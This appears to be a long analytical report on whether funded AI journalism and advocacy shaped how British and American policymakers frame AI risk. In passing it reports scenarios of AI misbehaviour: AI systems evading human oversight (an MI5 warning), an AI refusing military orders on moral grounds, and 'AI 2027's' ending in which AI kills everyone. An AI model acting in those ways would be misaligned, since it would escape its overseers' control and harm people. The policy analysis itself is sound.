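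The two sums buy different kinds of influence. Legislators who fear a hostile advertising campaign may change position without reading anything about AI. Fox News seems to have influenced members of Congress in a similar way, through their voters. Leading the Future can also use one well-publicised defeat to warn other candidates. Tarbell's reporters can't directly threaten legislators' seats, though an embarrassing story may put some of the same pressure on them.

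The super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has run a campaign through social media influencers. The campaign resembles funded journalism in that its message appears among ordinary posts, from someone the audience already trusts. But influencers with a paid brief usually have no equivalent of the editor who can reject a newsroom fellow's story.

OpenAI went further in April 2026 and bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology and business. An owner has more power than a donor because it can replace the hosts or close the show. The purchase does not prove that OpenAI has dictated what the hosts say, but they could have good reasons of their own to avoid offending it. A fair test would compare their coverage of OpenAI and its competitors before and after the sale.

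Each side points to the other's funding when raising money. When the Tarbell Center asked for donations in 2025, it cited Leading the Future as an example of industry influence that reporters should investigate. OpenAI's allies cite Tarbell's donors as evidence of an organised campaign against AI companies.

### Firewalls and disclosure notes

The Tarbell Center has an editorial firewall, a rule that bars donors and fundraisers from decisions about what to publish. Fellows take their assignments from the host newsroom, and Tarbell says it never directs their coverage or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, the owner of The Verge, told Tani the same. Tarbell also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, so readers can learn who its main donors are.

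In 2025, OpenAI complained about missing disclosure in an NBC News story, not the story's facts. Its representatives told NBC privately that the reporter's fellowship received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the article, and NBC added a note about the connection. The institute had supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, but readers still had good reason to want the note because the story presented the institute as a target of OpenAI's legal tactics.

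Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked independent reporting instead of answering its findings. This was a fair response to any suggestion that the story was false, but it does not answer the narrower complaint, since an accurate story can still need a disclosure. Coefficient's director of communications said the funder had no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani noted that fellows had written positive stories about AI and critical ones about Anthropic, but he suggested that editors should think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view. A media ethics expert he asked to judge the arrangement declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

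The argument spread to conservative outlets. Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, criticised Time and The Verge on Fox News's website in August 2026 for not disclosing their fellows' funding. Crosson told Fox that host outlets must disclose the fellowship on the reporter's author page, according to Amuse on X. The newsletter objected that few people visit those pages, which is probably true. The amount that a reader can learn depends on the kind of grant:

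| Funded work | Who controls the content | Where readers can learn of the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom fellow | Editors at the host outlet | Author page; sometimes a note in the story |
| Single story | The outlet that publishes it | Credit line with the story |
| Transformer | Its editor, at Tarbell | Ethics page |
| Machine Gods | Its two hosts | Programme credits |

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published in Dossier, another hostile newsletter, complains that most readers scroll past the credit line at the end of a funded story, though that objection applies to almost any disclosure. A more prominent note would help readers and might also reduce the story's influence, given how much the name on a document mattered to the Canadian officials Doberstein studied.

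The choice of which journalists to support can shape coverage, and neither a firewall nor a disclosure note can prevent that. The Tarbell Center selects people partly for their understanding of AI. In its 2025 appeal for donations, it listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale AI risks as one reason newsrooms cover AI badly, and attributed that scepticism largely to a lack of engagement with the evidence. Selectors who believe this may sincerely mistake an applicant's disagreement for poor understanding. Open Philanthropy classed its 2023 grant as building the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks, which is a narrower purpose than improving journalism.

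The writer of Amuse on X claims to have tested the selection. He applied for a reporting grant, asked several journalists he knew to do the same, and reports that Tarbell rejected him and every applicant he knew who was favourable or neutral towards AI. This would be worrying if most applicants succeeded, but a competitive programme rejects most people of every opinion. If one applicant in ten wins, for example, the chance that ten randomly chosen applicants all fail is

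0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

He gives neither the number of applicants nor the success rate of journalists who worry about AI. Tarbell could settle much of the argument by letting a researcher compare the earlier articles of successful and unsuccessful applicants.

### The row over Nvidia's chief executive

The dispute grew in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after what NPR called an alleged spy scandal (*Nvidia's CEO resigns after alleged spy scandal. What's next for the company?*, 2026). News reports had linked a woman with whom he had a relationship to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. According to Freedom Bunker, the Wall Street Journal then backed away from parts of its reporting and wrote that the links might be only circumstantial. Nvidia said senior government officials had told it that Huang posed no national security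 risk.

Hashim had called for Huang's resignation in Transformer on 9 November, three days before Nvidia announced it. Machine Gods devoted five of its first 11 episodes to the story, and one of its hosts, Kevin Roose, said on air that it might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War. Because Tarbell funded both Transformer and Machine Gods, Freedom Bunker presented them as parts of a campaign that benefited Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on chip sales to China than Nvidia does.

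Amuse on X went further and counted seven current Tarbell fellows with bylines or credits on stories about Huang within four days. Tarbell had 24 fellows at the time, so the other 17 had none, even though the head of the most important AI chipmaker had just lost his job. Any group of AI reporters would have covered that. The newsletter gives no figure for reporters without Tarbell money, the natural comparison group.

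The newsletter also claims that four fellows at four outlets published "one message" on 10 November, but by its own description each wrote about a different subject: national security risks, the effect on the chip war, America's position in the AI race, and who the woman was. Six New York Times reporters, none of them funded by Tarbell, had broken the story on 29 October. That scoop explains the timing of the later coverage better than shared donors do. Tarbell had also announced its grant to the show Machine Gods more than three weeks before the scoop, so the grant can't have been a response to the story.

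A stronger criticism concerns sources. Two of the fellows quoted the same expert, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. One of them disclosed her fellowship, but readers could not learn from that disclosure that the fellowship and her source's employer shared donors. Someone who read both articles might have counted the two fellows and Fedasiuk as three independent voices. Regulators face the same problem when they receive comments from a company and from a charity it funds. Fedasiuk may have been the right person to call, and he might have said the same thing without the grants, but readers who don't know about the connection can't take it into account.

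Machine Gods also shows a gap in Tarbell's editorial firewall. Tarbell promises that editorial decisions remain with the recipient. At Bloomberg, that means an editor with no stake in the grant, but at Machine Gods the recipients were Roose and Casey Newton, who own the show. NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026), a column by NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, found that NPR's editors do not review episodes before release, apart from excerpts for NPR's news programmes. McBride examined the advertisements that the hosts read for AI-related companies and mentioned that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which Newton discloses on air. Her column does not mention the Tarbell grant, although, according to Amuse on X, the hosts thanked Tarbell in the credits of an episode about Huang.

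Probably none of this moved officials. In early December, members of Congress criticised Huang at several hearings, which Roose himself recapped for NPR in Roose, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), *Looking back at a rocky week for NVIDIA*. But the original scoop and the resignation would have prompted hearings without a newsletter, and the critics cite no member who relied on Tarbell-funded work. President Donald Trump took the opposite view from Transformer. NPR's *Trump takes credit for Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported that he claimed credit for Huang's return and praised it as good for the economy.

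The critics' proposal that congressional witnesses disclose more of their funding would help researchers, whichever side they distrust. Amuse on X notes that the House asks outside witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments but not about large gifts from American donors. If committees required witnesses to name the main funders of their work, including companies, researchers could test whether witnesses with the same funder give Congress the same advice.

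### How funders measure success

The Tarbell Center mostly measures its output and potential audience. It aims to support 10,000 "high-quality stories" at major outlets by 2030, and its fundraising account also reports placements, fellows' later jobs, and the subscribers to its newsletter, Transformer, and the newspapers that have cited it. These figures show whether Tarbell is reaching newsrooms, but not whether officials find the newsletter useful. A citation in the Financial Times, for example, is evidence only that a journalist did.

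The story target could also reward the wrong work. Dossier's headline puts the cost of a Tarbell story at $7,600. If that hostile estimate were right, 10,000 stories would cost $76 million, about three times the total in the grant database. The cheapest way to reach the target would be to favour fellows who write several short pieces a week, because a six-month investigation would count as only one story.

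Tarbell considers who will read the work when it chooses what to fund. Its criteria for reporting grants include "reach to influential audiences", according to Granted AI, a listing site. Amuse on X quotes criteria that also count "catalyzing policy change" as a success. That phrase suits a campaign better than a newsroom, though ProPublica and other investigative outlets also want their stories to have consequences. An applicant's forecast of influence also doesn't show whether the published work had any.

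Video producers have a more precise measure. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, one of the small donors to Tarbell, and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, compared AI safety channels by how many minutes of viewing they obtained for each dollar. They adjusted the minutes for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveyed its message, and how closely the message matched what they thought people should hear. The raw figure is easy to calculate. If people watch a $10,000 video for a total of 200,000 minutes, the cost per viewer-minute is

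$10,000 / 200,000 = $0.05

The adjustments involve much more judgement. A donor who worries about extinction and one who worries about surveillance could give the same video very different scores. Even the raw figure is higher when a video holds people's attention, whether or not they believe what they hear.

Cost per minute is also a poor guide to influence on government. If 50 congressional aides each watched ten minutes of that video, they would account for 500 of the 200,000 minutes watched, or 0.25%, so the cost per minute would hardly change if none of them had watched. An evaluator could give the aides' minutes a much higher weight, but would first need to know that aides were watching, and then guess how much more their minutes should count.

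None of these measures records how officials describe AI before and after they encounter the funded work. Tarbell could invite Transformer's readers in government to take a yearly survey or, with subscribers' consent, match its subscriber list to their public speeches and letters. Either would cost little compared with a $16.8 million grant. Without such data, a funder can count the stories it paid for but can't tell whether any of them changed how an official frames AI.

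## How policymakers describe AI in surveys and documents

Researchers have measured how officials describe AI, but none has linked the results to what those officials read. State legislators and committees have talked mostly about AI's benefits and present harms such as discrimination. In Congress, members of both parties also describe AI as a race with China. The concern that humans could lose control of AI has become more visible in national politics since 2025, but only a small minority of members of Congress were raising it in January 2026.

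### Congress's tweets, 2017 to 2019

Schiff's Twitter study included 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted from January 2017 to December 2019. He made a keyword list for each of three frames: innovation (the economic one), competition and ethics. The ethics frame also covers transparency and safety, so it is somewhat broader than the present-harms frame. A message counted towards a frame if it contained any word from that frame's list, so one message could count towards all three.

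| Frame | Messages | Share of AI messages | Change from 2017 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 417 | 28% | Roughly steady, at 20–50% in any week |
| Ethics | 413 | 28% | From about 0% to about 50% |
| Competition | 187 | 13% | From about 0% to about 25% |

Keywords are a crude guide to what someone means. For instance, if a hypothetical senator had written that ethics rules would let China take the lead in AI, the message would have counted towards the ethics frame even though the senator opposed the rules.

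The ethics frame grew much faster in Congress than among the public, where it rose from 5–6% of messages to 8%. In The New York Times it rose from about 70% of articles on AI to more than 90%. Articles are longer than tweets and so have more chances to include a keyword, which could explain the newspaper's higher share but not the increase. Members of Congress may have picked up the ethics frame from journalists and specialists, or all three groups may have responded to the same scandals.

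Schiff's estimates don't firmly support his conclusion that the public influenced lawmakers only on AI's economic side. In weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more about AI than usual, Congress posted 22% more, or about one and a half extra messages. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame and 13% for the ethics frame, and only the innovation increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. But his published p-values imply that the two estimates differed by 0.20 messages a week, with a standard error of about 0.26 if the estimates are independent, so chance could easily explain the difference.

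The figures for the Times are more relevant to funded publications. When the Times ran one standard deviation more articles on AI, Congress posted 13% more about it that week. In the other direction, more activity in Congress went with about 8% more coverage. Schiff cautioned that outside events could have caused both.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, to follow up their email experiment, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI. They and Robin Jacobson analysed the answers in *How new issues become polarized*. Only 129 offices replied, just under 2%, from 44 states that did not include California or Texas. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are.

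Respondents in both parties worried about AI. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% said that its social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 27% said that its benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. About two-thirds preferred to start regulating immediately rather than wait. Few politicians would oppose the "careful management" of AI, and 96% of respondents supported it.

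| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating jobs | 30% | 18% |

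The survey included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it could detect only large differences between the parties. The 6-point gap in the first row has a 95% range from about −10 to +22 points, so the parties may have disagreed by more than 6 points. The 33-point gap on police use is too large to be due to chance.

The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical questions, both parties on average put "academic researchers and think tanks" second. That ranking may overstate how much legislators value the think tanks that funders support, because the survey treated the two as one group and Doberstein's Canadian analysts trusted academics considerably more.

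### How AI became partisan

Jacobson and her colleagues also followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four things that could divide the parties: how a bill's supporters defined the problem, how strict the remedy was, who testified, and which older policy dispute the bill became attached to.

In 2019, Idaho legislator Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that no such bias existed. Chaney then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept a requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

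A trade group for bail insurers helped draft and amend that bill. Its members earn money when defendants need bail, so software that helped more people go free without bail threatened their business. This fits Stigler's account of how industries shape regulation to their advantage. The arguments about transparency made the bill easier to support, but the industry had a large part in bringing it forward.

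Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews and obtain their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing in 2021 on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, 12 civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, some Republicans voted for limits on facial recognition. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The academics may have helped win Republican votes, but the second bill also restricted police and schools rather than private insurers, and the companies selling the software had little experience of lobbying.

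All of these bills became law, so the cases can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill. The researchers mainly conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one the parties already fight about. By that reasoning, the loss-of-control frame should have an early advantage, since neither party had a settled position on machines escaping human direction. But people who use that frame usually propose strict regulation of companies, and Republicans in the survey were already much less willing to accept formal rules.

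State legislators seldom treated AI as an emergency between 2018 and 2022. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from those years. Democrats were more supportive of bills that protected consumers, but he found no clear party difference on the rest, which mostly promoted economic development. When the interviewer asked whether officials saw AI as a massive risk, he answered that they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem".

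Congress also began with cooperation. In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* recalls this cooperation, but its reporter later compiled members' views one by one and called the results "strikingly partisan".

### The risks that state committees list

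By the time of *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, July 2026), 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports, most of them between 2023 and 2025. The study recorded every risk that the 18 reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
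|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

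None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk in the last row, which is the closest match to loss of control. One report, shown as 5%, mentioned human agency, a related but milder worry that people will stop making their own decisions. For cyberattacks and weapons, the article's text gives 13% instead of 16%. The true number is probably three reports, since three out of 18 is 17% and two is 11%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, as the researchers acknowledged, because they took the research documents from a collection meant to classify risks. Such a document will naturally list more dangers than a report on how a state agency might use chatbots. But shorter lists can't fully explain the difference, because the committees mentioned discrimination, misinformation and job quality about as often as the research did, and left out the most extreme risks in particular.

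The committees' purposes explain some of this. Eleven said they wanted to promote economic growth and ten to improve government services. A state agency can also do little about an AI system that escapes its developer. The people the committees consulted may have mattered too. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

Leading scientists and company heads warned publicly about extinction from AI in 2023, before most of the reports appeared, and Open Philanthropy had been funding AI policy work for years. Loss of control is still absent from the reports. This is evidence against either having a broad influence on state government, but weaker evidence about Congress, where funders concentrated much of their effort.

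### Loss of control in Congress and the House of Lords

*What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, is the closest thing to a full survey of Congress. Its author had one language model search for each member's public statements on AI and another score them. The scores measured how seriously members took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks), how much they worried about AI threatening humanity, and how much they focused on China.

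The models found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members. The author then listed 21 who took AGI seriously, about 4% of Congress. They were ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The author labeled Sanders, nine of the Democrats and four of the Republicans as showing at least some concern about safety. The other six Republicans and one Democrat worried mainly or only about losing a race to China.

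The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, but warned that the scores were noisy. A member who rarely speaks about AI may still hold strong views on it. But the list suggests that party has more effect on which danger a member sees in advanced AI than on whether the member takes the technology seriously.

The competition frame is the more widely shared of the two. The same author found that both parties were preoccupied with China and that the most conservative members were the most likely to mention only China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reported in April that the arguments behind AI bills might have more effect than the bills themselves, with few working days left before the elections. If so, a frame could dominate Congress even if no law results from it.

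Members also mix the frames. A House hearing in June 2025, called to discuss why American AI must lead, turned to machines escaping control. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", according to *Congress asks better questions*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asking whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, a question that fits both frames. Transformer is a subsidised publication with an interest in this subject, so its choice of quotations doesn't show how often members talk this way.

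Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an even harder case from an April 2026 roundtable. John McGuire, a Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal action. Such a refusal would literally be a loss of human control, but McGuire feared military weakness, not extinction. At the same event, a Democrat worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, and another Republican worried about fake pornography.

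By September 2026, members of both parties had made proposals amid fears that developers were losing control of their models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Bernie Sanders went furthest and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

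In Britain, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence on at least four days between 8 January and 3 February 2026, but the government had not adopted that framing in its own description of AI. The speakers included a Conservative, Lord Fairfax, and Labour's Lord Hunt and Baroness Berger, whose question appears in the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in January, was more cautious. She said that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could build it, and she mentioned opportunities in health care alongside the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

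### Counting words over time

These examples can't show how fast the frame spread, and nobody seems to have published a count of "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" in the Congressional Record, congressional hearings or Hansard, the British parliamentary record, through 2026. Such a count would take fairly little work, but the result would depend on choices that readers rarely see. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes research on how British MPs talk about AI, in which the researchers had to make many decisions about which texts to keep and where to set cut-offs, and found some of their techniques fairly useless.

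One difficulty is choosing search terms. Politicians also call climate change an existential risk and complain about loss of control at the border, so a researcher would need to count those phrases only when they appear near a mention of AI. "Superintelligence" has fewer other meanings, but a search for it would count a member of Congress who wants America to build it first the same as Sanders, who wants to ban it.

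The total amount of talk about AI also matters. Suppose members gave 200 speeches about AI in one year and mentioned superintelligence in 10 of them. Two years later, they gave 1,000 speeches about AI and mentioned it in 50. The count would have risen fivefold, but the share would still be 5%. Members would be talking more about AI without framing it any differently, which is agenda-setting at most.

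### Whether the funded frames are the ones that rose

The frames became common at different times, and only some of the timing fits the idea that funding was responsible. The present-harms and competition frames both became more common in Congress between 2017 and 2019. Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, too late to explain why members had begun to talk about China. The loss-of-control frame became prominent later, after Open Philanthropy had funded think tanks, congressional fellows and reporters. That order is consistent with the funding having had influence in Washington, but the state committees had access to much of the same writing and did not adopt the frame.

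The party pattern also has two possible explanations. The members most concerned about a threat to humanity are mostly Democrats, which could mean that funded writers reached Democrats more effectively. But Democratic state legislators already preferred formal regulation in 2021, and politicians who favour regulation have more use for a frame that calls for it.

Coincidences in timing are also easy to find. Suppose that officials' use of a term jumps in four months out of 24, and that an outlet with no influence publishes a major article in six months chosen at random. The chance that at least one article appears in the same month as a jump is

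1 − (20/24 × 19/23 × 18/22 × 17/21 × 16/20 × 15/19) ≈ 71%

A publisher could truthfully tell donors that officials changed their language in the month its article appeared, even if the article had no effect. Counting jumps in the following month too would make such a match more likely. Long-term trends are no more reliable as evidence of influence, because AI safety grants and speeches about superintelligence both grew after 2022, along with AI chip sales and almost everything else related to AI.

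Explicit acknowledgements in the Lords debates are better evidence. Lord Fairfax told the House on 8 January that ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from AI, had supported him in preparing his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt thanked the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI also drew up a bill against superintelligence, which a Labour MP introduced, and adds that bills of this type very rarely become law.

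Even these acknowledgements leave some doubt about whether ControlAI changed the politicians' minds. A peer who accepts help with a speech on superintelligence probably cared about the subject already. Fairfax also quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". ControlAI also helped these politicians directly, which is closer to Carter's briefings for senators than to a magazine subscription.

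A publication's subscriber list would be most useful if it recorded when each office subscribed. If offices that subscribed in January began using its framing before those that subscribed in June, a general change in mood would be a less likely explanation. Citations would be further evidence of influence, but members may cite a publication to support views they already held, so researchers would need to check what those members said beforehand.

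Staff surveys could fill some of the gaps, because aides often read things they never cite. A good survey would ask which sources an aide used for a particular letter or bill, and would list academics, think tanks and funded newsletters separately. It would also need a far better response rate than the 2021 survey. To detect a difference between 30% of subscribers and 15% of non-subscribers using the loss-of-control frame, researchers would need about 120 replies from each group. At a 2% response rate, they would have to contact 12,000 offices, which is more than the number of state legislators and members of Congress combined.

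## Tracing particular publications into AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Lord Fairfax's thanks to ControlAI connect one politician to one source, so they are more informative than a rise in the use of a word. Researchers who use process tracing look for such connections within a single case. They list the steps by which a publication could have influenced a decision, work out what evidence each step should have left, and do the same for rival causes.

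The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of evidence by how much they can prove. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain possible. For example, an essay must have appeared before a decision to have caused it, but many essays with no influence also appeared before it. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain if the publication had no influence.

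Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% belief that an essay influenced a minister, who then says she has read it. If ministers say this in 80% of cases with influence and 40% of cases without, the researcher's belief should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

Now suppose that an unusual phrase from the essay appears in her speech instead. If this happens in 30% of cases with influence but only 3% without, the belief should rise to

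(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 91%

For each publication below, the useful questions are whether the official read it, whether its wording recurs, whether the official's position changed afterwards, who paid for it, and what else was happening at the time.

### Britain in 2023

Two short texts from AI safety nonprofits made news around the world in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academic researchers.

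The letter made the more specific demand, a pause, and had less success, since no government ordered one. A week after the letter appeared, Britain published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. Officials must have written most of the white paper before the letter came out, so it is weak evidence that they ignored the letter. However, they did not take up a pause later either.

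The extinction statement clearly passes the wording test, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it on 26 October 2023 in the speech that announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. He warned that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he also told listeners not to lose sleep over it and said he would not rush to regulate.

It is less clear that the statement changed Sunak's mind. He had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Downing Street may therefore have learned the idea from the companies. The statement let Sunak attribute the idea to hundreds of experts.

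According to Time's article *Ian Hogarth*, the investor wrote a widely read essay for the Financial Times in April 2023, warning that the race to build "God-like" AI could at worst bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two months later, the UK government chose him to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend.

The essay may have helped to change the taskforce's purpose, but it cannot have led to its creation, because ministers had announced their plan for one in March. In April ministers still spoke mostly about giving Britain its own capability in the technology. By 18 June, the taskforce's job was to lead "vital AI safety research", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Sunak's own words at the time were too general to trace to anyone. IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur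 Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research* quotes him saying that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to develop AI safely.

Hogarth would also have been an obvious candidate without the essay. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies and, as BusinessCloud noted, had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. If the essay helped him get the job, it influenced policy by changing who held a post, much as several contributors to *Mandate for Leadership* influenced the Reagan administration by joining it. That September he appeared as chair of the taskforce before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, for its *Large language models* (2023) inquiry.

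A close match between a proposal and a decision can be misleading evidence of influence. In a report published on 13 June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute recommended that the taskforce answer directly to the prime minister. Five days later, the government announced that its chair, Hogarth, would do so. That was too little time for officials to read the report, redesign the taskforce and recruit a chair. The institute may have made its case in private beforehand, or it may have heard what the government was planning.

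Progress in AI is a simpler explanation for the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 a week before the open letter. The Spectator Australia attributed the taskforce to concern over the speed of progress. That concern also prompted the letter, the essay and the statement, so ministers and writers were partly responding to the same advances.

Sunak was selective about which warnings he took up. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. Afterwards Sunak interviewed Elon Musk and, according to the London Review of Books, tried to steer him towards saying that AI would create jobs. Musk replied that no one would need to work. Sunak had talked publicly about extinction the week before, but he seems to have been less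 comfortable with unemployment. A government could respond to the risk of extinction with a summit and a research institute, while mass job losses would have required far more expensive policies.

In February 2025, less than 16 months after the AI Safety Institute got its name, the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities and to study loss of control, so the change set back the present-harms frame more than the loss-of-control frame. Much of the work that the writers of 2023 wanted went on, which a study tracking only the institute's name would miss.

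### "Situational Awareness" and a Manhattan Project for AI

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI by about 2027 and predicted that the American government would take charge of building it. He wrote that reliably controlling such systems was an unsolved problem, and that America needed a secure lead over China partly to have time to solve it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the essay's assumptions about how soon AGI would arrive.

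That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its leading recommendation. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI companies and to give their equipment the highest priority in defence supply. Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, later wrote that the recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once.

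The essay came out five months before the recommendation, early enough to have influenced it. The commission's chapter drew on a hearing held in February 2024, before the essay appeared, but the chapter's key findings on AI concern chips, computing power, models and data, and do not mention AGI. The idea therefore seems to have entered the report separately from the research on China.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he "put this idea on the table", having warned his colleagues to expect surprises about how advanced China was. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview. He had also been an adviser to Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI in 2023, so he had other ways of hearing about AGI.

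The phrase "Manhattan Project" is also weak evidence. For decades, Americans have compared large government projects to the building of the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, describes the idea as widely discussed in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" brought it into the mainstream. He may have popularised the proposal, but commissioners could also have heard it in person.

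One of them, Jacob Helberg, arranged many meetings between policymakers and technology executives united by hostility to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Responsible Statecraft. Tong, reporting for Reuters, identified him as a senior adviser to Palantir, which sells software to the military. He also helped to run the Hill and Valley Forum, which started as an idea for a dinner with four tables of ten, according to Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025). By July 2025 the forum was co-hosting an AI summit with President Trump as the main attraction. Helberg would have had good reasons to support the recommendation even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

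If the commissioners did draw on the essay, they used only part of it. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to protect AI laboratories from spies and to solve the control problem before the machines became too capable. The two specific actions the commission recommended do neither. When Axios asked how the commission had considered the danger that humans could lose control, Kuiken acknowledged risks but mainly said that he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government.

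Congress did not act on the recommendation in the form the commission proposed. Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme uses AI to speed up scientific research and is not a race to AGI. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology had come true or were on course. Most of its political proposals had made no progress or been reversed, and the government had loosened export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to the end of the decade, so the political results could still change.

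### "AI 2027" and the vice president

Daniel Kokotajlo, who is also a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes the next few years month by month, as AI systems take over AI research and China steals an American model. In one ending, the companies keep racing and the AI systems kill everyone. In the other, the companies slow down in time, but a small group ends up with enormous power. The next month, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

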